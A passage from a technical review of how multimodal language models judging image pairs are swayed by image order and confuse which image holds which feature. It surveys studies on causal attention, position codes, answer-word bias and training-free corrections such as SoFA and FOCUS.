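Varying the price gives a more informative measure. Buecheler and colleagues raised the price of one card until the model stopped choosing it, which measures the premium the first slot is worth. This premium is the choice model's b/a expressed in money. In text, it was at most 3.2% of the price for the models whose choices depended strongly on price, including GPT-4o. It was 14% for GPT-4o mini and more than 80% for Amazon's Nova Micro, whose choices were largely unaffected by price.

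In the screenshot run, the model still chose the first card in 78% of trials when one card cost 30% more. The costlier card came first in half of the trials, so the model must have chosen it at least 56% of the time when it came first, even if it always chose the first card when that card was cheaper. The first slot therefore appears to have outweighed a 30% higher price. The costlier card's picture may explain part of this, because the researchers had improved it and the model rated it as slightly more premium. The model may also give less weight to a price it has to read from an image.

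At the other extreme, Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured one slot by about 5 points on GenAI-Bench. If half of the benchmark's roughly 900 pairs flipped, a 5-point gap would be only about two standard errors from zero, so the result is modest evidence of a weak preference.

### What the size depends on

The task can matter as much as the model. When the two images were swapped, GPT-4o changed 31% of its verdicts on image edits and 60% on interfaces. It was also much less accurate on interfaces, averaging 60% over the two orders, than on edits, where it was right 73% of the time when it named a winner. This fits the choice model, in which a preference for one slot decides close comparisons. The same pattern appears within a single task in the screenshot trials, where the first card's share of choices fell from 100% at equal prices to 89% at a 5% price difference and about 80% at larger ones.

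Gemini 3.5 Flash, the most stable judge of edits, was far less stable in *Squoosh Bench* (2026), which asks models to predict the outcomes of 318 past website A/B tests. Each outcome is a win for the original page, a win for the new version or inconclusive. Gemini gave the same prediction in both orders on only 53% of tests, compared with 83% for Qwen3 Next 80B and 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. Those two models accept only text, so the benchmark was not a straightforward test of comparing images. Some runs also failed, which may have lowered Gemini's figure. Even so, a judge's stability on edits is weak evidence that it will be stable on websites.

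Larger models reversed their verdicts less often within the Qwen3-VL family, where all three sizes judged the same designs. Newer or more capable models did not consistently do so. On the interface pairs, GPT-5 reversed its verdicts about as often as GPT-4o, and o1 did so more often than either. On the edits, Qwen3.5 Plus reversed more verdicts than the earlier Qwen3-VL-32B.

Allowing ties probably raises some judges' stability. Gemini 3.5 Flash named no winner on 16% of edits in the original order, more than twice the rate of any other judge. If it had been forced to choose and all of those pairs had flipped, its 90% stability would have dropped to around 74%. Qwen3.5 Plus named no winner on only 2%, so the option does little for it. Qwen3-VL-32B flipped on 45.5% of edits, where it could declare a tie, and 46.3% of designs, where it could not, but the tasks differ in too many other ways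 to conclude that ties have no effect. A proper test would give one judge the same pairs with and without the tie option.

GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, the newest commercial models in these image studies, were both fairly stable on edits. None of the studies includes GPT-6 Astra or other models of its generation. GPT-5.5's result on edits is weak evidence of how its successors would handle interfaces, because GPT-5 did so badly on interfaces.

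### The favoured slot is not fixed

On the interface pairs, most models favoured the second slot, but LLaVA-NeXT-7B favoured the first by 14 points. The models in *TASTE* leaned toward the first slot, as did the Qwen model that selected images in *When the Judge Acts*. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an older Qwen model, favoured the second interface by 48 points. Either the direction changed between versions or it depends on the task.

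GPT-4o's results make the second possibility more likely. GPT-4o strongly favoured the second interface, but the model in the screenshot run, which may have been GPT-4o, always chose the first of two equally priced products. The two set-ups used different wording and probably gave the model the images in different ways, so the cause of the reversal is unclear.

A text judge's preferred slot can also change with the task. GPT-4o-mini favoured the first answer in *The Coin Flip Judge?*. But when Zhang and colleagues had it compare summaries of news articles, it picked the second slot in both orders on 273 pairs and the first slot in both orders on 27. A tester therefore cannot measure a model's slot preference once and subtract it from results on other tasks.

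### Why some text judges look almost unbiased

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) reports very little position bias. Language models ranked five written responses at a time, producing 15,000 rankings. If position had no effect, the response in each position would come first in 20% of rankings. The shares ranged from 17.9% to 22.4%, and the correlation between a response's position in the prompt and its final rank was 0.047. With so many rankings, even a small deviation of 2.4 points is probably not due to chance.

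These figures limit the average slot preference, but they do not measure flips. A judge could choose a different winner each time the responses were shuffled and still rank each position first a fifth of the time. Averages can also hide opposite preferences on different questions. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, close to an even split, but it showed a statistically significant preference for one slot on 24 of the 29 when each question was examined separately.

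Norman and colleagues provide a closer comparison. Their measure is half the absolute slot-preference rate when there are no ties. For pairs of written answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 0.002, and frontier and reasoning models were generally less biased than small or cheap ones. Qwen 3 8B was the most biased, at 0.192. On the same scale, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 0.28 and o1 scored 0.41 when comparing interfaces, so all three favoured a slot more strongly than any of the text judges did.

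Images may not be the reason, because winners on the interface pairs are hard to predict, while written answers may differ more obviously in quality. Judges can also be extremely biased on other text. Zhang and colleagues' results imply that, given two equally good summaries, Claude Haiku 4.5 would pick the second about 99% of the time, GPT-4o-mini about 76% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash about 55%. To find out whether images make position bias worse, researchers would need to give the same judges text pairs and image pairs that people find equally hard to choose between.

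## Why does an image's position influence the verdict?

The best-supported explanation is that two standard features of language models, causal attention and position codes, make a model process an image differently depending on where it comes in the input. When researchers changed both features together, answers became almost independent of order. A model's tendency to output certain answer words, such as "A", can add to the effect. These explanations do not yet predict which position a given model will favour.

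### What the first image's tokens lack

A language model processes its tokens in layers. In each layer, an operation called attention updates every token with a weighted mix of information from other tokens. Models that write text use causal attention, which lets a token use information only from itself and earlier tokens, because later words don't exist yet when the model predicts the next one. Suppose the clean edit of the street comes first and the smeared one second. The tokens for the smeared road can take in information about the clean road, but the tokens for the clean road contain nothing about the smear. If the question comes after both images, its tokens can use information from both, so the model can still compare them, but the information it has about each image depends on their order.

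The asymmetry could favour either position. Extra context could make flaws in the second image easier to detect, which would favour the first, or make its strengths clearer, which would favour the second. The asymmetry matters mainly when the images are separate. In a composite, the tokens usually run row by row across both edits, so neither edit comes entirely before the other.

In *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference*, Pei, Huang and colleagues (2025) let earlier image tokens in the open model LLaVA-7B draw on later ones, without retraining the model. Its score for describing changes between two images rose from 16.2 to 16.7, and its score for describing how two images are related rose from 16.6 to 18.1. Preventing earlier tokens from drawing on later ones therefore seems to reduce accuracy slightly. These scores don't measure whether the answers depend on the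 order of the images.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replay Before You Reply*, studied the same restriction between an image and a question. They gave models the image and the question twice, so that the second copy of each could draw on both. Average scores across 12 benchmarks rose by 1.7 points for GPT-5.4 mini, 1.1 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.3 for Claude Haiku 4.5, so causal attention probably still limits recent commercial models. But some of the gain may come from the extra tokens, since a blank image in place of the second copy also helped some models.

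### An early test with many images

*Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, by Xinyu Tian and colleagues, tested whether models use images in some positions better than in others. Each prompt contained 5, 10, 15 or 20 unrelated photographs and one question, such as how many cats each photograph shows. The model returned a list with one answer per photograph, so the researchers could calculate its accuracy at every position. They shuffled the photographs in each example four times so that difficult ones would not cluster at one position.

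Most open models did best on the last photographs. With ten photographs, OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 51.8% on the first and 59.7% on the last. With twenty, it was 36.8% and 50.2%, while random guessing would have scored 34.5%. GPT-4o did well on the first and last photographs and worst on those in the middle. Earlier research had found the same pattern in text models given many documents.

These results do not carry over directly to a judge comparing two images. A pair has no middle, and the gap between first and last grew with the number of photographs, so the gap is probably smaller with two. A model may also perceive an image more accurately without preferring it. For example, a judge that perceives the second edit better may be more likely to notice a smear in it and choose the first.

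To test whether causal attention contributes to the bias, Tian and colleagues changed the mask, which determines which tokens can draw on which. One version prevented each photograph's tokens from drawing on any other photograph, while another let them draw on all the others, including later ones. Both changes made accuracy more even across positions, which is evidence that causal attention does contribute. Both also lowered accuracy, most of all when the photographs were isolated, presumably because the models had learned to work with the original mask.

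The researchers conclude that causal attention between images is the main source of the bias. Their experiment does not fully support this, because they left the models' position codes unchanged. Causal attention between images also cannot explain OpenFlamingo's advantage for late photographs. Tian and colleagues explain in a supplement that models of its type keep images outside the text sequence and feed them into the text through a separate attention step.

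### SoFA, a partial change to the mask

Their correction, SoFA (short for "soft attention"), mixes the causal mask with the one that lets images draw on each other in both directions:

M = (1 − σ)M₁ + σM₂

M₁ is the causal mask, M₂ is the two-way mask, and σ is a number from 0 to 1. Each mask has a one where a token can attend to another and a zero where it can't. Where tokens of the first image would attend to the second, M₁ has a zero and M₂ has a one, so the mixture is σ. SoFA multiplies the attention weights by the mixture's values in every second layer. It leaves attention between pieces of text unchanged and needs no training.

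The open model Idefics2 answered 41.6% of position-independent questions from the BLINK benchmark differently between its best and worst image shuffles. SoFA reduced this to 12.4%. Accuracy across several benchmarks typically rose by 2 to 3 points. On NLVR2, which tests comparison of image pairs, the average for five models rose from 84.8% to 86.6%, though one model, Mantis, lost 0.3 points. The NLVR2 figures use only the benchmark's own image order, so they do not measure how often SoFA prevents an answer from changing when the images are reordered.

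The best value of σ depends on the task, as these averages over the five models show.

| σ | NLVR2 (image pairs) | MVBench (video frames) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no change) | 84.8% | 34.9% |
| 0.25 | 85.4% | 37.3% |
| 0.5 | 86.3% | 36.6% |
| 0.75 | 86.8% | 35.1% |
| 1 | 85.4% | 34.2% |

Video frames have a meaningful order, so it makes sense that a high σ hurts performance on video. But Tian and colleagues found no single σ that suited every task, and they needed 32 labelled examples per task to choose a value.

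The five models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers collected their example answers from GPT-4o in October 2024. The problem has persisted since then. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 multimodal models and found that order affected all of them. Even the best one changed its answer in 13.4% of trials. Those trials reordered text and documents as well as images, so the figure is not a flip rate for image pairs alone.

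### Changing the position codes as well

A language model also gives each token a position code, which makes attention depend on how far apart two tokens are. In *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026) changed the codes and the mask separately and together. They asked questions about one image, each with four written options, and tested all 24 orders of the options. Fixing the codes gave each option the same codes wherever it appeared in the list, and fixing the mask let it attend to the same other options each time. The table gives the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B on 75 questions.

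| Position codes | Mask | Same answer in all 24 orders |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 49.3% |
| Fixed | Original | 20.0% |
| Original | Fixed | 26.7% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 96.0% |

Fixing only the codes or only the mask made the model less consistent than fixing neither, probably because the two then implied different orders. Fixing both made it far more consistent, and small Qwen and InternVL models reached about 95% consistency. However, LLaVA's average accuracy fell from 39% to 32% even though its answers became more consistent.

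For questions about two images, Cheng and colleagues then tried a design in which both images started from the same position code and neither image's tokens could attend to the other's. On 1,000 yes/no questions, the share answered the same way in both image orders rose from 73.5% to 98.8% for LLaVA, from 81.5% to 98.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B and from 87.9% to 99.5% for InternVL3.5-4B. Qwen's accuracy rose by nearly 9 points, while the accuracy of the other two changed by less than one. The few answers that still changed with the order probably did so because of rounding. In the test with written options, the same design was fully consistent once the researchers used more precise arithmetic.

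This is the strongest evidence here about image pairs, because the researchers changed only the codes and the mask, without any training. But their questions had answers like "yes" and "no", which don't name an image. Under this design, the model computes the same output whichever image comes first. If it had to say whether the "first" or "second" edit was better, it would give the same answer in both orders, so swapping the images would always change which edit it chose. A judge with this design would need labels that stay with the images when they are swapped, and it could still prefer one of the labels.

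### Preferences for particular answer words

Some answer tokens, such as "A", may score highly whatever the images contain. In the choice model from the section on testing, b is the overall bias toward one slot, so it includes both this token bias and any preference for the slot itself.

Atabuzzaman, Asgarov and Thomas (2025), in *Benchmarking and Mitigating MCQA Selection Bias of Large Vision-Language Models*, separated the effect of position from the effect of the letter by reversing the letters. The models they tested matched a photograph to one of four written descriptions, labelled A, B, C, D or D, C, B, A. On the hardest questions about birds, LLaVA-1.5-13B chose "A" nearly three times as often as "A" was correct, wherever the letter appeared. Qwen2.5-VL-3B chose the first description too often when it was labelled D, so a preference for the letter A cannot explain all of its errors.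 Both models were fairly balanced on easy questions and became more biased when the descriptions were more alike, as the choice model predicts.

Letters can also make answers less stable. Cheng and colleagues found that when LLaVA-1.5-7B had to name a letter, for only 17% of 191 questions did it choose the same content in every order of the options. This rose to 61% when they removed the letters and compared the model's scores for the options themselves. Letters therefore caused much of the instability, but many answers still changed without them. Both of these studies used written options, but the Qwen model in *When the Judge Acts* also preferred the first image even without letters.

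If each answer word had a constant advantage, a tester could measure it once and remove it. PriDe, a method from 2023, does this by estimating how much a model favours each answer on average and dividing the model's probabilities by that estimate.

### Attention to one image, an answer naming another

A constant correction does not work well when the bias depends on where the correct image is. Xian, Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Logit-Attention Divergence*, where they gave models several photographs and a caption and asked for the number of the matching photograph. With eight photographs, LLaVA-OneVision was right 99% of the time when the match was in position 7 and never when it was in position 4.

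The researchers then measured how much attention the last token before the answer gave to each photograph. Because some positions attract attention whatever they contain, they corrected for position. After this correction, the photograph with the most attention was the right one 91% of the time, but the model's answers were right only 32% of the time. The researchers called this mismatch logit-attention divergence (logits are the model's scores for the possible answers).

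Their calibration uses attention to correct the answer in five steps:

1. Take five examples with known answers and rotate the photographs so that the match appears in every position. For each position i of the match, average the model's probability of answering j. Call this P(j | i).
2. Remove the effect of the match itself. The method assumes that a match multiplies the probability of its own position by a constant γ, and estimates γ as the largest ratio P(i | i) / P(j | i). Dividing each P(i | i) by γ, and leaving the other values alone, gives the bias B(j | i).
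3. Average the attention that each position receives over the rotated examples. This shows how much attention a position attracts regardless of content.
4. For a new question, use the two layers that give the images the most attention. Divide the attention to each photograph by the average for its position, and convert the results into probabilities πₖ that the match is in position k.
5. For each answer j, calculate the expected bias Σₖ πₖB(j | k). Divide the model's probability of j by this number, and choose the answer with the highest result.

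Suppose the model compares two photographs and gives "1" a probability of 70% and "2" a probability of 30%. In the calibration examples, the model typically gives these same probabilities when the second photograph is the match. If attention points clearly to the second photograph, the method treats the higher probability of "1" as bias. The division then leaves the two answers in the ratio 1 to γ, so the method chooses "2".

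The table shows the accuracy of LLaVA-OneVision with four photographs, which were either random or chosen to look alike.

| Method | Random photographs | Similar photographs |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 67.5% | 49.6% |
| Instruction to ignore the order | 50.5% | 39.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 45.4% | 36.2% |
| SoFA | 59.7% | 43.3% |
| PriDe | 68.0% | 53.8% |
| Corrected attention alone | 96.1% | 64.4% |
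| Full calibration | 98.7% | 71.1% |

Telling the model to ignore the order made the position bias worse, and so did asking it to reason first. Reasoning doesn't hurt every model, though, and it raised InternVL3-8B's score from 69% to 78% on random photographs. The comparison with SoFA may be unfair, because Xian and colleagues say that SoFA replaces causal attention with two-way attention but don't mention tuning σ for the task. With full calibration, LLaVA-OneVision chose the same photograph in all five shuffles for 97% of the random sets, up from 20%, but for only 51% of the similar sets.

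The method suits caption matching because the right answer is also the image that deserves the most attention. When comparing quality, however, a judge may attend more to the worse edit because it has a smear. Results on other multi-image tasks fit this concern. On forgery detection, corrected attention alone scored 86.0%, compared with 35.0% for the model's own answers. On a visual-quality task, attention scored 49.0% and the model's own answers 49.8%, and the full calibration reached only 53.0%. Calibration may also help less with a pair, because the main results come from sets of four or eight images and the uncorrected model did worse as the number of images grew. It requires access to attention weights, which rules out most commercial models.

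The divergence shows that the model's attention contains information missing from its answer, but because it is a correlation, it doesn't show which part of the model causes the wrong answer. Xian and colleagues attribute the error to the stage that turns internal information into an answer. They found the same bias when letters, Roman numerals or number words replaced the digits, so a preference for particular digits cannot be the whole cause.

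Research on text judges is closer to the pairwise task. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a simple classifier used a judge's internal state just before its verdict to predict whether the verdict would flip if the order were swapped. For all four judges, it predicted flips better than methods using other information, including the verdict itself. This too is a correlation, but Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026) tested the effect of intervening. In *Opening LLM Judges*, they edited the internal activations of 41 text judges as the models ran, and located pathways that carry position bias. Edits in the middle of the network changed verdicts, so the bias in these judges probably does not arise only when they choose the final word. Image judges may use different pathways.

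### Describing the left image first

Chaudhary and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-VL-7B began with the left photograph in 97% of its descriptions. AIN, a model fine-tuned on Arabic, did so just as often, even though Arabic runs from right to left. Only these two models received the neutral instruction "Describe the image".

Chaudhary and colleagues suspect that the models' architecture causes the bias, for instance through how position codes or the vision encoder represent left and right. They reached this view by elimination and did not alter any part of a model to test it. The annotation guidelines for two large training datasets contained no instruction to start on the left, but annotators may do so anyway. The Arabic result is also limited evidence against an effect of reading direction, because fine-tuning adjusts an existing model and may leave its earlier biases in place. The researchers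 acknowledge both limitations.

A judge can describe the left edit first and then choose the one on the right, so the order of description does not reveal a preference. The study's other measure, the difference in total length between descriptions written from left to right and those written from right to left, does not reveal one either. InternVL2-8B wrote 473 more characters on average when going from left to right, but this figure does not separate the text about the left photograph from the text about the right one.

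The order of description could still affect a verdict, because each new word depends on the text before it and attention to the images may fade during a long answer. A tester could check this by having a judge describe the right image first on half the pairs and seeing whether its choices change. But some models may not follow that instruction. On pairs of screenshots, Qwen2.5-VL-7B usually began with the left one even when the prompt asked it to go from right to left.

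## Why do models attribute one image's features to the other, or confuse left and right?

At least three faults can make a model credit or blame the wrong image. Content from the two images can mix, the model's answer can fail to reflect its comparison, or the model can apply the words "left" and "right" to the wrong sides. The evidence comes mostly from tasks simpler than judging quality, such as matching captions or finding copies of a shape.

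### When the content of two images mixes

In *Mitigating Cross-Image Information Leakage in Multi-Image Understanding with Large Vision-Language Models*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether a second image changes what a model reports about the first. They took 500 pairs of slightly different images from the VisMin dataset and offered three captions for one image in each pair, the target: its own caption, the other image's, and a merged one. In their example, one image shows yellow tulips, the other shows red roses, and the merged caption mentions both. They gave the model either the target alone or both images.

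Qwen2.5-VL-3B favoured the correct caption when given only the target image. When the second image was added, the probabilities of all three captions centred near one third, so the model could barely distinguish them. Park and colleagues call this cross-image information leakage. In one of their examples, changing the second image from irises to sunflowers changed the model's answer from "tulips and irises" to "tulips and sunflowers".

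However, a merged caption accurately describes the two images together, so a model that overlooked which image the question was about could choose that caption without mixing the two images' features internally.

That explanation does not work for Qwen3-VL-8B. Its accuracy fell from 85.3% to 76.7% when it saw both images, but it chose the merged caption less often than before. If every answer was one of the three captions, the model must have chosen the other image's caption more often, by over 8.6 percentage points, so the added errors came from describing the wrong image.

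Park and colleagues also measured the similarity between a model's internal representations of different images. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the average similarity rose from 0.340 when the model processed the images separately to 0.366 when it processed them together. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it hardly changed (0.336 separately and 0.335 together), even though this model chose merged captions more often with two images. The similarity measurements are therefore weak evidence that blended representations cause the errors.

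### A correction that hides one image at a time

Their correction, FOCUS, needs no training. It works in four steps:

1. For each image, make a version of the prompt in which random noise covers all the other images. Keep the images in their original order.
2. Make one more version in which noise covers every image.
3. Run the model on each version and record its scores for the next token.
4. Add up the scores from the versions with one clear image, subtracting a share of the noise-only scores each time.

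The final scores are Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − αℓ₀), where ℓᵢ are the scores with only image i clear, ℓ₀ are the noise-only scores, and α sets how much to subtract. Two images require three runs, which the model processes together, so Qwen3-VL-4B and 8B took only about 35% to 55% longer to answer.

In the main tests, a model receives two images and a caption and must choose the image that matches. It then repeats the task with the other image's caption, and scores a point only if it is right both times. Guessing at random each time would score 25%, and always choosing the image in the same position would score zero.

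| Model | Image pairs | Without FOCUS | With FOCUS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Winoground | 39.8% | 58.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Winoground | 54.8% | 70.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VisMin, relations and counts | 53.3% | 61.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | VisMin, relations and counts | 56.7% | 59.1% |
| InternVL3-2B | VisMin, relations only | 1.3% | 10.9% |

The last row suggests that FOCUS corrects more than leakage. InternVL3-2B scored far below the guessing rate, most likely because it named the same slot for both captions on nearly every pair. The noise-only run shows which answer the model gives by default, so subtracting that run's scores should weaken a preference for one slot, which may account for some of the gains.

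Park and colleagues tried to measure how much the noise and the subtraction each contributed. On a validation set, accuracy was 76.2% with both, 71.4% without the noise and 61.9% without the subtraction. But these figures match 16, 15 and 13 correct answers out of 21, so the set apparently contained only 21 questions. On the larger test set, removing the subtraction lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

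FOCUS may also work better for matching captions than for judging quality. On Winoground, the best setting for five of six models replaced the hidden image entirely with noise. Each run therefore showed only one of the two pictures, and the method combined two separate checks against the caption. If a judge compared a clean edit with noise and then a smeared edit with noise, it would presumably prefer the edit both times, and a faint smear might hardly affect the total. On MIRB, a benchmark that includes comparison and multi-step reasoning, the best settings left the other images mostly visible, and the largest gain among six models was 1.8 points.

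Showing a model one image at a time does not work well either. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered about each MIRB image separately and then combined its written responses, its accuracy fell from 50.5% to 38.2%.

Park and colleagues also tried SoFA, the correction for position bias that lets information pass between images in both directions. It lowered accuracy on MIRB for four of the six models, which they take as evidence that leakage and position bias are distinct problems. This evidence is weak because they used one fixed setting for SoFA, whose best setting depends on the task, and because accuracy on MIRB does not measure either error directly.

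### Attributes copied from a neighbour

Models can also attribute one object's features to another within a single image. In *InstaBind-Lite*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 524 images containing rows of three to six similar objects, such as cars of different colours. Their 9,580 questions include "What color is the leftmost car?" and "Where is the red car?" They counted a wrong answer as misbinding if it matched another object in the row.

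| Model | Misbinding, share of all answers | Misbinding, share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 5.8% | 29% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 9.3% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 13.7% | 57% |
| InternVL3-8B | 14.0% | 60% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 34.0% | 75% |

These counts probably include some ordinary mistakes. Nearly a fifth of the questions ask for an object's position in the row, and a wrong answer is usually another object's position. A model that only misread the colours would therefore often appear to have copied another object's position.

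Across seven models, 77% to 85% of the misbindings matched an object next to the correct one. Xu and colleagues see this as evidence that neighbouring objects compete. The effect is smaller than it looks, because most rows contain only three objects. A model that picked another object in the row at random would pick a neighbour about 60% of the time.

A composite also places two similar edits side by side, so a judge may make the same kind of error. The error rate could be quite different, though, because each edit fills half the picture, while the benchmark's objects are smaller and there are more of them to confuse.

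### Comparisons that do not reach the answer

In the shape-matching test from *Seen but Unsaid*, a simple classifier applied to Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state picked the right option more often than the model did. The classifier was still 21 points ahead after Zhang corrected the model's letter scores for any constant preference for certain letters, so such a preference does not explain the difference.

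The model could also do the parts of the task separately. When the shapes had familiar names, it named the marked shape correctly about 82% of the time and, given a shape's name, always found its letter. But it answered only 63% of the combined questions correctly.

Zhang then removed or amplified the signal that the classifier had used. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points, so although the model contains this signal, it does not seem to use it to choose its answer.

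The pattern was different for photographs. In one task, the model had to match a point marked in a photograph to the same point in another view of the scene. In the other, it had to match the marked point to the same part of a different object of the same kind. For both tasks, Zhang also read the visual tokens at the marked points and the options. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B, where guessing would score 25%.

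| What the model had to match | Correct answers | Classifier, just before the answer | Visual tokens compared with the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies of a shape | 41% | 64% | 36 points higher |
| The same point in two views | 77% | 80% | 6 points higher |
| The same part on two objects | 44% | 43% | 16 points higher |

For parts of different objects, the classifier did no better than the model's own answers, but the visual tokens contained more information, so the loss seems to happen before the model turns its result into an answer. The visual-token figures are somewhat inflated, because that method was given the locations of the points, while the model had to find them itself. They are also uninformative for exact copies, whose pixels are identical.

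The comparison depends on a small set of attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention within each layer. Zhang found 32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B through which tokens of the second image draw on matching places in the first. Spreading these heads' attention evenly over the first image reduced accuracy on shapes from 41% to 24%, about the guessing rate, and accuracy on two views of a scene from 76% to 44%. Doing the same to other sets of heads lowered accuracy by at most 4 points. On parts of different objects, changing the 32 heads in this way made little difference, which suggests that the untrained model hardly used them for this task.

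Zhang changed this by training these heads to match tokens differently, using 2,000 examples of the third task and added parameters equal to about 0.02% of the model's size.

| What Zhang trained in Qwen3-VL-8B | The same part on two objects | Exact copies of a shape |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.0% | 41.4% |
| The 32 comparison heads | 71.2% | 55.1% |
| Random heads in the same layers | 67.7% | 45.1% |
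| All layers, with a similar number of parameters | 79.2% | 40.2% |

Training the comparison heads recovered 28 points on the targeted task, but training random heads recovered almost 25, so most of the gain did not depend on which heads were trained. Zhang found stronger evidence for the comparison heads' role by copying only their attention patterns from models trained in all layers into the original models. This reproduced 21% to 51% of the gain, while copying patterns from random heads reproduced at most 7%.

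In InternVL3.5-8B, training the comparison heads raised accuracy on parts of different objects from 35% to 61% but lowered it on exact copies from 53% to 37%.

None of these tasks involves judging which image is better. Comparing two edits of one photograph is probably most like comparing two views of a scene, where the model answered well and the classifier found little beyond what the answers showed. The shape test may therefore exaggerate how much a judge knows about two edits but doesn't express. If a judge's answer does not reflect its own comparison, something else must determine the verdict, possibly a slot preference. With only two candidates, any resulting error would name the other image and look like misattribution, even if the model had never confused the two.

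### Where "left" and "right" come from

A vision encoder has its own position codes, which record the row and column of each image patch. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* tested whether these codes determine a model's answers about left and right. The researchers mirrored the column codes without changing any pixels, so in an image W patches wide, a patch in column w (counting from zero) received the code for column W − 1 − w. In a separate test, they did the same to the language model's codes.

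The questions asked whether one object was to the left or right of another. The table covers only questions that a model answered correctly for both the original picture and a real mirror image of it.

| Model | Answers changed, encoder's codes mirrored | Answers changed, language model's codes mirrored |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 83.3% | 0.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 95.4% | 0.3% |
| InternVL3-2B | 88.5% | 2.5% |
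| Qwen3-VL-4B | 93.9% | 2.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 95.5% | 1.2% |

Mirroring the encoder's column codes changed only 3% to 8% of answers about up and down, so the mirroring did not simply scramble the picture. Removing the column information from the first three models' encoders lowered their accuracy on left and right to about 50%, the rate expected from guessing.

The mirror still causes some general disruption, and with only two possible answers, any disruption that changes an answer looks like a reversal. Randomly shuffling the column codes helps separate the two effects. Shuffles that reversed the order of the two objects changed more answers than shuffles that kept it, by 19 to 31 percentage points, but even the shuffles that kept the order changed 17% to 44% of answers. Qwen2.5-VL-3B also tended to answer "left" when its codes were disturbed. On a second benchmark, which also offered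 "on" and "under" as answers, the mirror switched 72% to 95% of left-right answers to the opposite side.

The evidence about the language model's codes is weaker for Qwen2.5-VL, because its column codes hardly affect attention. In InternVL3-2B, mirroring the codes changed the attention calculation far more but still altered few answers. Changing the order of the visual tokens had little effect in any of the three model families.

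### What this implies for composites and separate images

The experiment used questions about objects in ordinary pictures, so applying its results to judges is an inference. In a composite, the encoder's column codes probably determine which edit the model calls "left". One of the study's controls came close to testing this by shifting the column codes by half the picture's width, wrapping around at the edge, so that the two halves exchanged codes. This changed 78% to 84% of the answers.

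When a tester sends the two edits as separate images, the encoder restarts its column codes for each one. Those codes can show where a smear is within an edit, but not which edit came first. The model has to work that out from the order of the tokens, the language model's position codes, and any labels in the text. A model could therefore be reliable about left and right in composites and still confuse first and second, or the reverse.

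A small test supports this distinction. The researchers cut pictures into left and right tiles and had InternVL3-2B's encoder process each tile separately. Accuracy on left-right questions fell from 73.1% to 66.7%, and fell further when they swapped the tiles, so the language model was evidently using the tiles' order. The test used one small model that was not designed for the task, so it is weak evidence of how often larger models confuse separate images.

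When InternVL3 receives a composite, by default it divides the image into up to 12 tiles and adds a small version of the whole. With the small version included, reversing the order of the tile columns and the tokens within them changed only 2.8% of answers. The encoder's codes for the small version may be enough for the model to tell left from right.

### Answer words with a pull of their own

A model can locate an object correctly and still give the wrong word for its position. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Diagnostics of Spatial Lexical Bias*, asked nine open models where one object was relative to another in simple computer-generated scenes. Some models answered perfectly when the options were "left" and "right" but failed when the researchers added "behind", regardless of the order of the options.

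Ma and colleagues selected 55 extreme cases in which accuracy was perfect with two options and fell by at least 80 points when a third was added. The average drop was 98 points. When the added option was instead an irrelevant word such as "violin", accuracy fell by only 17 points. When it was a spatial word, 98% of the wrong answers were that word.

A simple classifier could still read the correct relation from the models' internal states in 99.8% of the cases they answered wrongly, compared with 13.7% when a blank image replaced the scene. The researchers could also restore the right answer by copying the internal state from the two-option question into the three-option one, but only in the later layers.

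Instructions barely helped; with them, accuracy on these cases was at most 10.7%. Training only the language model, on scenes with a single pair of objects, raised accuracy with three options from 2% to 92%. The vision encoder stayed the same, so it could not have been the main obstacle.

Ma and colleagues chose cases in which the models answered correctly when given two options, so these models were not swapping left and right. The results show that adding a spatial word as a third option can lead a model to change a correct answer. A judge's third option is usually "tie", which is not a spatial word, so the size of this effect does not predict how offering ties would change a verdict.

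### When the answer should reverse with the order

In *Lost in Space?*, Deng, Qiu and colleagues (2026) showed models two photographs of the same scene and asked which of two camera movements led from the first view to the second. Swapping the photographs should reverse the answer. On 300 pairs, GPT-5 reversed its answer 59.7% of the time, the best result of any model. Most others scored near or below the 50% expected from guessing. A model that always gave the same answer would score zero.

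Ordinary mistakes on a difficult question could account for GPT-5's inconsistency, so the 40% figure doesn't show that it lost track of which photograph came first on those pairs. GPT-5 was right on roughly 65% of these questions. A model that is right 65% of the time, with independent errors in the two orders, would reverse its answer when the photographs are swapped on 0.65² + 0.35², or about 55%, of pairs. GPT-5 did so slightly more often.

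Two other findings also point to the difficulty of the question. The models could tell whether a picture of a dog or a picture of a cat came first, so they had access to the order in an easy case. Most models still failed when Deng and colleagues told them how an object had moved between the views. If an object shifts to the right, the camera has usually moved to the left, but the models often did not apply this rule. A model that makes this error gets the direction wrong even if it doesn't confuse the photographs. Like any order swap, the test would also miss a model that always confused the two photographs.

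### Counting misattribution when there are two candidates

Fairly recent models make misattribution errors on simpler tasks, but none of these studies measures how often a model judging the quality of two images attributes a flaw to the wrong one, either in its verdict or in its written reasons.

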